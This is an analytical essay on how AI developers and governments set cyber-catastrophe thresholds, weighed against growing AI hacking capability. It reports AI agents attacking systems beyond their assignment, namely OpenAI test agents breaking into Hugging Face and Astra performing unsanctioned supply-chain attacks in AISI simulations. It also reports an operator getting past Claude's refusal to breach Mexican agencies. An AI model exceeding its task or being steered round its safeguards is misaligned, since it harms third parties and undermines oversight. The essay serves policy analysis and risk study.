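OpenAI warns that a Critical model could lead to lone actors "hacking military or industrial systems", which sounds a lot like Panetta's 2012 speech. Whether AI companies took over the older picture of catastrophe is a separate question from whether their warnings are exaggerated, because an inherited warning may be accurate and people can exaggerate a danger without borrowing from earlier warnings.

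### Where the pairing with biological weapons came from

AI companies grouped cyber risk with biological weapons before they had any thresholds. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked outside experts to look for four dangers in the model: help with nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons; greater cyber risk; risks from connecting the model to other tools; and self-replication. OpenAI (2023) described the results in a paper for Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. The cybersecurity experts found that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities in short pieces of code but was poor at writing exploits for them. The weapons testers found that it could sometimes save several hours of research. OpenAI didn't connect these modest results to any particular disaster.

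In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and four other companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to test their models for "national security concerns, such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas". The detailed list of what they would test for covers biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyber, tool use and self-replication. Apart from an item on bias, it closely matches what OpenAI's experts had looked for in GPT-4. The commitments don't describe a cyber catastrophe, though an accompanying fact sheet, quoted in WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), named biosecurity and cybersecurity as examples of "the most significant sources of AI risks".

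In a commentary that month from CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, Caleb Withers argued that the two dangers belonged together because AI was getting better at both code and science. Companies had trained models on the huge amount of computer code available online, which helped the models find vulnerabilities. Researchers had also shown that a system built on GPT-4 could plan and carry out scientific experiments, some of which involved making chemical weapons.

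On 30 October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023). Its definition of a potentially dangerous model, which CNAS (2023) quotes, gives as examples models that could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, escape human control, or enable powerful cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in "a wide range of potential targets". Two days later, 28 countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration. They were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from AI, but didn't explain what a cyber catastrophe would look like.

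OpenAI finished its first thresholds that December. Aleksander Mądry, a machine learning researcher who led OpenAI's work on catastrophic risk, told a Senate forum that the company wanted to get beyond "hypothetical scenarios" and measure that risk (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, 2023). He listed cybersecurity among four priorities but cited no past attack.

Twelve days later OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The company said that dividing risks into categories would let it test each one separately, hire specialists and design suitable safeguards. The document called its thresholds "speculative". It defined a catastrophe partly as hundreds of billions of dollars of damage but cited no source for the figure. Its only outside link is to a post on scaling policies by the testing group now called METR. The rest lead to OpenAI's own pages, including one about the July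 commitments.

The July commitments, the Bletchley Declaration and OpenAI's papers of 2023 don't mention Pearl Harbor, Panetta, RAND's exercises or the Lloyd's blackout. No document establishes that the thresholds came from the older warnings. Informal influence is quite possible, since anyone writing about attacks on industrial systems in 2023 had probably heard some version of those warnings, but showing it would require drafts or interviews.

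Some people moved from cyber policy into AI policy. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI, had written *The Hacker and the State* (2020), which argues that governments mostly use hacking for espionage, sabotage and influence in their everyday rivalries. Any picture of cyber conflict he brought to the White House was closer to Clapper's than to Panetta's. Paul Nakasone, who had led both the NSA and Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in June 2024, after OpenAI had chosen its categories and written its first Critical threshold.

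### The case that the thresholds exaggerate

Whatever their origin, the thresholds may still rest on an exaggerated picture of cyber catastrophe. The harm in OpenAI's definition far exceeds that of any cyber incident on record.

OpenAI is also much vaguer about how cyberattacks would cause such harm than it is about biology. In both versions of the framework, it explains the Critical threshold for biology by describing pathogens that spread easily and kill a large share of the people they infect. It expects that a new one could kill millions. For cyber, it writes only that exploits for all software would or could lead to "catastrophe". It doesn't estimate deaths or explain how an exploit would lead to casualties.

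A "unilateral actor" who hacks military systems and wants a catastrophe would need a state's skill and a terrorist's recklessness, a combination that listeners could also take from Panetta's speech. In 2023, OpenAI chose its categories as warning signs for "any catastrophic risk scenario we could reasonably envision". This approach has the same weakness as RAND's exercises, because people may imagine a disaster that nobody could cause.

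Putting cyber in the same table as biology may add to the exaggeration. After reading about an engineered pathogen, readers will easily picture one person releasing a program that kills on its own, although the most destructive self-spreading programs so far have erased or locked data.

These are good criticisms of OpenAI's reasoning, but the one about the size of the harm is the weakest. OpenAI says it will take precautions if a model could make a $200 billion attack possible, not that such an attack is likely. A high threshold can even make a company slower to act, because the company can ignore abilities that would only lead to smaller losses.

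Precautions against an unprecedented disaster also have to be taken before there is any record of one. OpenAI accepts in a footnote that some risks may need safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". That is reasonable, but it means the company can't use past attacks to support its judgement, so it has to explain especially well how the disaster would happen. It hasn't done so for cyber, and that omission is better evidence of inflation than the dollar figure.

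### The case that they caught a neglected danger

One could also argue the opposite, that AI policy took cyber too lightly until 2026. The July 2023 commitments mentioned useful defensive applications for cyber abilities but not for any other danger on the list. OpenAI described an industry working group that would let companies confidentially warn each other about dangerous abilities. It said the group would initially focus on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication, deception and manipulation, but did not include cyber. Anthropic's scaling policy has never had a cyber threshold.

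On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos was too good at hacking for a general release. *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* (Krishnan, 2026) describes what the model could do. Engineers with no security training asked it one evening to find vulnerabilities and had working exploits by the morning. It found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers, that gave an attacker without a password complete control of a machine. It turned known vulnerabilities into working exploits 72.4 per cent of the time. It had also found thousands of zero-days, and software makers had fixed fewer than 1 per cent of them.

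Krishnan, a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center and a reserve naval intelligence officer, had spent six months studying AI-assisted attacks and thought his own forecast had become too cautious within a day. He compares Mythos to the atomic bomb because its makers may lose control of it, and he worries most about non-state groups. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, shares this concern and told Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, that such models make it "much easier for non-state actors to take down critical infrastructure". Hendrycks said that power plants and water systems often go years without updates because changing one part may break others.

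Mythos also changed policy. Defense One (2026) reported that the model had driven discussions in Washington about how quickly AI could find vulnerabilities, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had added to the concern. In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, agencies were to define these models by their cyber abilities, using classified tests.

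The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director and others. This clearly links AI policy to the institutions behind the older warnings, since the NSA played the enemy in Eligible Receiver 97, but the link came nearly three years after the first AI categories. The government had also stopped pairing cyber with biology and now defined dangerous models by cyber alone. Brianna Rosen, a research director at the think tank IAPS, objected that officials might then miss other dangers, such as models that could help make biological weapons.

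The speed of progress is the best evidence for this view. In 2023 GPT-4 was bad at writing exploits, and OpenAI has since pointed out that it published its framework "well before" models came near these levels. Less than three years later, Astra could build a complete chain of exploits for a hardened browser. People who thought in 2023 that AI might soon become an excellent hacker were right, and a policy without a cyber threshold had no rule ready when that happened.

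Whether this ability will lead to a catastrophe is a separate question. Krishnan lists three points that sceptics make: attackers mostly succeed because defenders manage their systems badly, cyberattacks rarely achieve decisive political results, and the difficulty of tracing attacks constrains attackers as well as defenders. He writes that these points held before Mythos but no longer do. His reasons mostly concern the first point. He argues that an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to fix them all, and that companies fix flaws slowly. It isn't obvious that a better exploit would make political aims easier to achieve or an anonymous attacker's threats more believable.

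The claim that developers neglected cyber also fits some companies better than others. It fits Anthropic's scaling policy, though Anthropic's stated reason was partly that defenders can use the same abilities, so its lighter rule may reflect that judgement rather than neglect. OpenAI has tracked cyber since 2023 and is stricter about it than about biology in one way. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cyber is the only category in which reaching a threshold triggers safeguards against a model that misbehaves on its own.

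### The case that they watch for the wrong kind of harm

A different criticism is that focusing on one enormous event, as both arguments so far do, leaves out the harm that cyberattacks are already doing. Clapper's 2015 forecast of a steady series of smaller attacks describes the years since much better than Panetta's speech does. Ransomware has killed people a few at a time, and no single attack on a hospital has come close to meeting any company's or state's definition of a catastrophe.

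Repeated losses can matter as much as a rare disaster. If the trillion-dollar version of the Lloyd's blackout had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, its expected cost would be $10 billion a year. One extra attack as costly as NotPetya every year would cost the same, and nobody would have to imagine it. (The 1 per cent is only an illustration.)

OpenAI's first framework covered this kind of harm. A model reached the Medium level for cyber if, for example, it saved attackers more than half their time on important tasks. OpenAI said this would improve "the quality or quantity of attacks" and could also help less skilled groups that relied on phishing and purchased tools. The level had little practical effect, because OpenAI could still release Medium models. In 2025 it dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had played no part in how it ran the framework. A model that makes ordinary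 cybercrime somewhat easier now falls below every threshold in the framework, though OpenAI still monitors and restricts such use outside the framework.

There is a good argument for giving the largest events special rules. A hundred small blackouts spread over ten years are easier to bear than the same losses in one week, when hospitals run out of fuel at the same time and every power company needs the same repair crews. Police, insurers and security firms also have plenty of experience with ordinary attacks, but nobody has experience with a national cyber disaster. These are reasons to cover both kinds of harm, but they don't justify a definition of catastrophe that excludes accumulated losses.

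OpenAI's two thresholds partly cover both Clapper's and Panetta's pictures of cyber catastrophe, so the AI thresholds did not inherit only one. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that High abilities could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" while Critical ones could open "unprecedented new pathways". The High threshold is therefore something like Clapper's picture on a much larger scale, and the Critical threshold is closer to Panetta's.

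### Three losses measured against two definitions

Which losses count depends heavily on the definition. The table applies OpenAI's definition of severe harm and California's SB 53 to two real attacks and the standard version of the Lloyd's scenario. It treats "hundreds of billions" as at least $200 billion.

| | NotPetya | Change Healthcare | "Business Blackout", standard version |
|---|---|---|---|
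| Estimated loss | $10bn worldwide | $3.1bn for UnitedHealth | $61bn in direct losses, or $243bn in lost GDP |
| Deaths and injuries | None reported | None proven | No total for deaths, but 10,000 people need treatment |
| Reaches OpenAI's level? | No, about a twentieth of it | No, less than a sixtieth | Only if lost GDP counts |
| Reaches SB 53's level? | Probably | Probably not | Probably |
| Counts under SB 53 with people directing the attack? | No | No | No |

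OpenAI counts "economic damage", a broad term that could include lost sales, repairs, delayed treatment and perhaps the slower growth that follows a shock. The company doesn't say which of these it includes, and that choice determines whether the blackout would meet its threshold. If only direct losses count, and not lost GDP, even the longer version of the scenario, at $130 billion, would fall short. Only the extreme version, at $223 billion, would qualify.

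SB 53's $1 billion test covers only property damage or loss. NotPetya probably still passes it, though some of the $10 billion was lost business. UnitedHealth's $3.1 billion was mostly response costs and lost business. The $22 million ransom is more clearly a loss of property, but it is far below the threshold. A court might put a value on the stolen medical data of 190 million people, but that would be hard.

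In the blackout, most of the direct losses are output that businesses can't produce without power, so they wouldn't count as property damage either. The attackers also break 50 large generators, but repairing or replacing these would have to cost more than $20 million each on average to reach $1 billion. The scenario can also qualify through injuries, because 10,000 people need treatment after the chemical leak and SB 53's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California's threshold is lower than OpenAI's, but it leaves out most lost income, so it doesn't cover everything that OpenAI's does.

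The bottom row of the table matters most for AI companies. SB 53's cyberattack clause applies only when a model attacks without meaningful human oversight, while OpenAI's framework also fully counts help given to a human attacker. A model that only helps human attackers could therefore raise serious concerns under OpenAI's framework but none under the SB 53 clause.

### Can many moderate attacks add up to severe harm?

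If AI helped criminals carry out 65 attacks in a year, each as costly as the one on Change Healthcare, the total would be just over $200 billion, enough to reach OpenAI's level of severe harm. OpenAI warns of this kind of surge in ordinary attacks when it explains its High threshold.

It is much less clear that this would pass OpenAI's test for which dangers to track, because severe harm also has to be "instantaneous or irremediable". Each attack would harm its victims at once, but $3.1 billion is not severe by OpenAI's definition. The combined harm would be severe but would build up over the year. Companies could install fixes after the first few attacks, the police could go after the gangs, and OpenAI could withdraw or restrict the model.

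OpenAI could reply that the criterion applies to a whole category of ability, and cyber qualifies as long as one plausible disaster meets it, such as a sudden national blackout. Once OpenAI tracks the category, it can set a lower threshold for other reasons. This makes the framework consistent, but oddly, cyber seems to need the prospect of one great event to qualify, even though OpenAI's more realistic concern, which it emphasises at the High level, is a large number of smaller events. Those smaller events would probably not have been enough to get cyber onto the list.

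A wave of attacks could still meet the criterion. If gangs launched all 65 in the same week, the severe harm would be immediate. Slow repairs could also make the harm irremediable in practice. Krishnan notes that nobody can update a nuclear plant's control system without planning, or halt a reactor whenever a new flaw appears. If attackers kept finding flaws faster than owners could fix them, defenders might not be able to stop the wave after the tenth attack.

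OpenAI's treatment of persuasion suggests that its criteria tend to exclude gradual harm. In 2023 it tracked AI that was good at changing people's minds, partly because such AI could affect elections. It stopped in 2025 because these risks didn't fit its criteria, and wrote that many of them needed solutions across society. It didn't say which criterion persuasion had failed. OpenAI could cover accumulated cyber losses by adding a threshold for total losses over time, such as $200 billion of additional losses in a year. It would be hard to measure how much of the total was due to AI, since gangs were already increasing their attacks without it.

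### What Astra's release can tell us

Astra's release is the only test so far of OpenAI's Critical threshold, and it is better evidence about OpenAI's planning than about whether the threshold is in the right place. OpenAI's 2023 framework described a hypothetical case in which staff forecast that a model would become Critical for cyber within six months, which left time to prepare. With Astra, OpenAI had only a few days of test results to go on. It had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update.

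OpenAI had also lowered the threshold. The 2023 wording required a model to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects". In 2025 OpenAI reduced this to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, but it failed all of Irregular's hardest challenges. It probably wouldn't have met the 2023 condition, though a model could always qualify instead by inventing and carrying out a new kind of attack. A lower threshold may be wise because it gives more warning, but reaching it is weaker evidence that a catastrophe has become possible.

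In the three months after OpenAI released Astra, nobody publicly blamed the model for a catastrophe. That shows very little about whether the threshold is too low. Suppose Astra without safeguards would create a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year, and OpenAI's safeguards prevent nine out of ten catastrophes. The chance of a catastrophe within three months would then be only about half a per cent, so we should expect none that autumn whether the model is extremely dangerous or not dangerous at all.

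OpenAI placed substantial safeguards on Astra. It limited access to the model's advanced cyber functions and made the model refuse more requests from accounts OpenAI considers risky, accepting that the safeguards would sometimes block legitimate security work. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Neither the safeguards nor the simulation shows how much damage the model could do without these restrictions.

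Safeguards also work only when they are switched on. OpenAI believes the safeguards it already had in place for customers would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but the agents involved were in an internal test that ran without them. A thief who copied a model like Astra could also run it without OpenAI's monitors.

Other developers are likely to catch up. According to Krishnan, Anthropic estimated in April 2026 that open models, foreign programmes and others would match Mythos within six to 18 months. Once attackers can run such models on their own computers, without refusals or monitoring, a year without a catastrophe will be much better evidence than it is now that OpenAI set its Critical threshold too low.

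## Whether AI removes the limits that sceptics relied on

The sceptics' practical case rested on five limits: attackers need skilled people, knowledge of the target, control over the effects and a motive, and victims can often repair the damage quickly. Sceptics inferred these limits from attacks that people planned and carried out by hand. Since late 2025, AI models have done more of that work, both in tests and in real break-ins.

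In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) make the broadest argument that AI is removing the limits. They work at RAND, Cisco and Dreadnode, a company that builds AI hacking agents. They agree with the sceptics that cyberattacks have achieved less than early theorists predicted, but they blame the limited speed and number of human hackers. If they are right about the cause, AI should remove that constraint. They concede that nobody has publicly documented a complete strategic campaign run with AI, which makes much of their argument a forecast.

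### Skilled labour

The best-known evidence that AI can replace scarce experts comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic held back in April 2026 because it was so good at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations that make or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in that software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they considered serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

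The security writer Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). The research group Epoch AI combined the results of about fifteen hacking tests in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and concluded that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, mostly on tests of turning a known flaw into a working exploit. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws, because Glasswing also came with up to $100 million of free computing, and older models might have found as many with that budget. Mythos found a single minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data.

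Schneier may therefore have been right about finding flaws, but exploits matter more for the limit set by scarce skilled labour, because very few people could write a reliable one.

A real attack also takes many steps after the first break-in. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can complete such attacks on simulated networks, which it calls ranges.

| Range | What it simulates | First model to complete it |
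|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network, in 32 steps | Mythos Preview, in 3 of 10 attempts (April 2026) |
| Cooling Tower | An attack on an industrial control system, in 7 steps | A newer version of Mythos Preview, in 3 of 10 attempts (May 2026) |
| Zero Energy | A company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, in every completed run (reported December 2026) |

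AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that two years earlier the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of the two Astra models, failed that range every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026)

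The break-in cost $50, far less than the $200 million that specialists at the Naval War College exercise budgeted in 2002, but their budget covered attacks on four industries and this test involved only one imaginary company. The test was also easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and Thesis9 points out that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. But real networks sometimes lack an effective security team too, as the Ukrainian power companies did before the 2015 blackout. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

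Attackers can also get better results by using more computing power. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models that predate Mythos, found that multiplying the computing budget by the same factor brought a similar gain each time, with no sign of levelling off. The models are also improving fast. AISI measures how long a hacking task, in hours of expert work, a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had exceeded that trend.

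Real attackers have begun to use AI in the same way. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, probably working for the Chinese state, had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did most of the work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting the stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The hackers got into only a few of the organisations, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. A Chinese state group presumably had skilled hackers already, so this case shows AI saving experts' time more than replacing them.

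A break-in at nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 is better evidence about labour, because one person using Claude and ChatGPT seems to have carried it out. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Claude at first refused to help, but the operator got round the refusal within 40 minutes. The operator then achieved far more than one person could have done alone.

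CSIS still calls the operator capable and notes that they directed every stage. It thinks moderately skilled groups gain the most from AI, because the best hackers could already do most of this and beginners can't tell when a model has made a mistake. That was a fair reading of the evidence in the spring of 2026, but it is less convincing after Zero Energy, because a model that completes the whole attack by itself doesn't need someone to correct it.

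AI has clearly made labour less of a limit on attacks against office networks. Terrorists and other beginners have gained less in practice than the tests suggest, because the best models refuse most requests for help with attacks and their makers monitor how people use them. Both obstacles disappear once people can download equally good models.

### Knowledge of the target

The slowest part of Sandworm's work in Ukraine was learning to operate the grid. The first detailed evidence on whether AI shortens this stage comes from the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility, one of the Mexican victims.

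Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reconstructs the attack from more than 350 files that investigators recovered, most of them AI-written programs. In January 2026 the attacker got into the utility's office network and used Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that linked the office network to the industrial side, identified it as a possible route to the water system, and rated it an important target. The attacker had not told Claude to look for industrial equipment and showed no sign of knowing much about it. Claude read the manufacturer's documents and tried to log in, but every attempt failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

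The attacker could therefore have come across a water system without looking for it, which is a new danger. Someone who breaks in to steal records may now learn within hours that the same network leads to pumps. But an attacker who finds a way to a control system still has to disrupt it. Dragos, which sells security to industrial companies and might benefit from alarm, said that current models gave attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems. It also said it had not seen AI compromise and disrupt infrastructure by itself.

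The Monterrey attacker used models from before Mythos. Mythos Preview failed AISI's first test of it on Cooling Tower, an industrial cyber range, but it got stuck in the part that simulated ordinary office computers rather than the industrial part. A newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts. This is the strongest public evidence that a model can carry an attack through to industrial equipment without help. OpenAI published nothing comparable when it classified Astra as Critical.

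Still, the range has only seven steps and no staff to take over by hand. Real plants also differ from one another. A model can read manuals and stolen diagrams much faster than Sandworm's engineers could, but the manuals may not show later rewiring. An AI system could make the same kind of mistake that spoiled Sandworm's 2016 attack on Kyiv, because testing a destructive command on the target plant could alert its operators. Stuxnet's makers reportedly had centrifuges to practise on, and a better model wouldn't give attackers that equipment.

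AI has weakened this limit by making industrial systems easier to find and recognise, but it is not known whether AI has made them much easier to damage. Attackers can also do without specialist knowledge of these systems if they choose a cruder aim, such as locking staff out, as hackers did at American water systems in July 2026.

### Control of effects

Maschmeyer argued that attackers have to trade speed, intensity and control against one another. Bahrami and colleagues think the trade-off exists because people can't keep track of everything a large attack involves. An AI system could adapt to each target and still hit only what its operators intended. They leave open whether this would end the trade-off or only weaken it.

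Their main real-world evidence is a series of attacks on Iran that they attribute to Israel. In October 2021, an attack disabled about 80 per cent of Iran's roughly 4,300 petrol stations, but the attackers warned the emergency services and deliberately spared some stations. In June 2022, hackers caused a spill of molten steel and a fire at a steel plant in Khuzestan, after checking on the plant's cameras that the floor was clear of workers. These attacks were both intense and well controlled, which counts against the view that hackers can't achieve both at once.

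The six attacks that Bahrami and colleagues list are weak evidence about AI. Four of them took place before 2024. Bahrami and colleagues argue that only AI could monitor so many hidden footholds at once, but the Israeli AI systems they describe are used to process intelligence and choose bombing targets. The attacks more likely show that a very good intelligence service with years of access can control the effects of its operations without much help from AI.

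AI agents also bring a new way to lose control. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be taking a test. AISI later simulated such tests, with the programs that would normally block this behaviour turned off, to see whether a model would attack systems outside its assignment. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own test, in which Astra never went after the tempting targets around its task. A model's behaviour probably depends a lot on how the testers set up the exercise, so an attacker couldn't easily predict it either.

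The risk that an AI agent will act beyond its target gives spies and careful governments a reason not to use one, but it offers less protection against other attackers. If a gang wanted a ransom from one company, its agent could also shut down the company's suppliers. NotPetya did most of its damage after it spread beyond Ukraine. How AI will affect this limit is unknown, and giving attackers more control would not necessarily make a catastrophe more likely.

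### Motive

Attacks have become more common because they are cheaper. The security company CrowdStrike, cited by CSIS, counted 89 per cent more attacks by groups that use AI in 2025 than in 2024. Most of these attacks used familiar techniques, and some of the increase may come from existing groups adopting AI.

The attackers in the known cases also had familiar aims. The hackers in Anthropic's November 2025 report were spying. The Mexican attacker stole government data and civilian records. Bahrami and colleagues describe a Chinese group that used Claude for nine months against Vietnamese telecoms companies and government databases, apparently to collect intelligence. Hackers also broke into several American agencies in autumn 2026. Adam Segal, who co-wrote *The Cyber Gap*, said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that these intruders seemed to want data rather than disruption. He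 cautioned that some might be Iranian and that investigators were still working out who was responsible.

This evidence is incomplete because AI companies can see how people use models on the companies' servers, but not how they use models they have downloaded. Still, nothing so far suggests that AI makes people want to cause mass disruption.

AI could still make the few groups that already want to carry out a destructive attack more dangerous. Suppose 200 groups are capable of such an attack and one in a thousand capable groups would want to carry it out. The expected number of groups both able and willing is then 0.2, so there would most likely be none. If AI raised the number of capable groups to 20,000 and the share stayed the same, we should expect about 20. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning works with others. The share might well rise too, since today's capable groups include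 many governments with a lot to lose.

For states, the question is whether AI makes an attack more useful. Gartzke argued that cyber threats work badly because a state that proves it can attack also shows the victim what to fix. Bahrami and colleagues reply that a state whose AI constantly finds new flaws can reveal one and still have others to use. This answers that objection well, at least until the victim uses similar AI to find the flaws first. It doesn't address Gartzke's other point, that somebody has to exploit the confusion a cyberattack causes, usually with an army.

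CSIS also worries that AI can erase the habits in writing code and emails that investigators often use to identify hackers. A government that expected to stay anonymous might fear retaliation less. But it would also find it harder to make demands, so anonymity is more useful to an attacker who only wants to do harm than to one who wants a concession.

AI has left states' motives largely unchanged. If the Chinese government had no reason to black out Chicago in peacetime before Mythos, it still has none. But the sceptics' argument about motive is now weaker when applied to small groups, because it was strongest when almost everyone capable of a large attack was a government or a gang seeking profit.

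### Fixing flaws first

AI can also help defenders by finding and fixing flaws before anyone uses them. Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge this as the main counter-argument to their case. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 86 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and fixed 68 per cent. Big Sleep, a Google system, found a flaw in the database program SQLite that was known only to attackers, who were about to use it. The process from detection to repair took 48 hours.

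Glasswing is a less encouraging example. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers of open-source software, many of whom are volunteers, and the maintainers had fixed 75. Anthropic said that people couldn't check and repair flaws fast enough, and that this was now harder than finding them. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

When Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck looked again in September, Anthropic's public record listed 202 fixes out of 26,153 findings, or 0.8 per cent (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). But most of the findings had not yet been checked. Of the roughly 2,500 that had reached a maintainer, about 8 per cent were listed as fixed. Another Anthropic page gave 421 fixes, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two figures.

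He also found that the backlog was less dangerous than it looked. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers called only 51.3 per cent so. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that attackers were known to have used only 1,363 of 100,000 flaws disclosed during 2026. Defenders could therefore do well by quickly fixing the few per cent that attackers would use, if they could identify them.

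In October 2026 researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use. The PHP project released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their websites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

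A shared flaw like this could have caused correlated failure on a large scale, and defenders seem to have stayed ahead of attackers for the first few days. But five days is a short time, since Bridgewater put the average gap between disclosure and exploitation at 11 days, and a thief who got in quietly might go undetected for months.

### The November outages

Hurried fixes can cause failures of their own. *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) lists what went wrong over six days in November. On Thursday the 12th, Microsoft's email failed for users in more than 70 countries. On Friday, the American aviation authority halted takeoffs nationwide for the longest period since September 2001. On Monday, customers of Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and other banks had trouble reaching their accounts, and United Airlines delayed departures for about 90 minutes. On Tuesday, some of Apple's services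 and a classified NSA network went down.

Bank executives and NSA sources told Congress that hurried security updates were to blame (Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he was 98 per cent certain that it was not a cyberattack. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. Engineers were installing emergency fixes deep inside important systems within hours, often without the usual tests.

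Hurried updates are a plausible cause of most of the outages, but this is not proven for every case, and some may have been unrelated. Some of the organisations gave more ordinary causes, such as a router or a network upgrade, and The Straits Times reported that the director of national intelligence saw no sign that the outages were connected.

Several of the outages lasted only hours, but Microsoft's services took a day or more to recover, and the host of the Council on Foreign Relations podcast said that the insurer Allstate's website had been down for nearly a week. Closing serious flaws may still justify such outages. But they show that AI can't speed up defence as much as it speeds up the search for flaws, because somebody still has to test each fix on systems that other systems depend on. An operator whose bad update has just grounded an airline may also wait longer to install the next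 one, which would give attackers more time.

### The defender's window

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the optimistic view in *The Defender's Window* (August 2026). Like Bridgewater's analysts, he hopes that defenders with early access to the best models can fix old flaws before attackers catch up. He adds that new code should contain fewer mistakes, because OpenAI is training models to write it securely and to prove mathematically that it does what it should. The number of flaws would then fall, and the advantage would shift permanently to defenders. Anthropic made a similar argument when it announced Mythos.

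OpenAI acted on this idea the same month. It gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests about hacking, because many had complained that the ordinary models wouldn't help (Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)).

Brockman's example shows both the promise and the difficulty of using AI to find and fix problems. He asked a publicly available OpenAI model to check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour. That is impressive, and few people would have bothered to do it by hand. But Brockman owned the site, and nobody would have suffered if it had gone down. A water company can't let a model experiment with its pump settings, and updating industrial equipment can also mean stopping the plant.

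The window may also be short. Brockman conceded that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's safeguards, were only a few months behind in hacking. Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). By that estimate, attackers could download a model as good as Mythos Preview by October or November 2026, and one like GPT-6 Astra by March or April 2027. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) argues that Chinese models had already reached a level similar to Mythos by September.

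Seven months is enough for a browser maker, which can send a fix to most of its users in days, but far too little for a small water utility. In July, hackers locked water utilities out of controllers that the utilities had left connected directly to the internet. Security specialists had warned against such connections for years, and attackers didn't need Mythos to exploit them.

### Who gains overall

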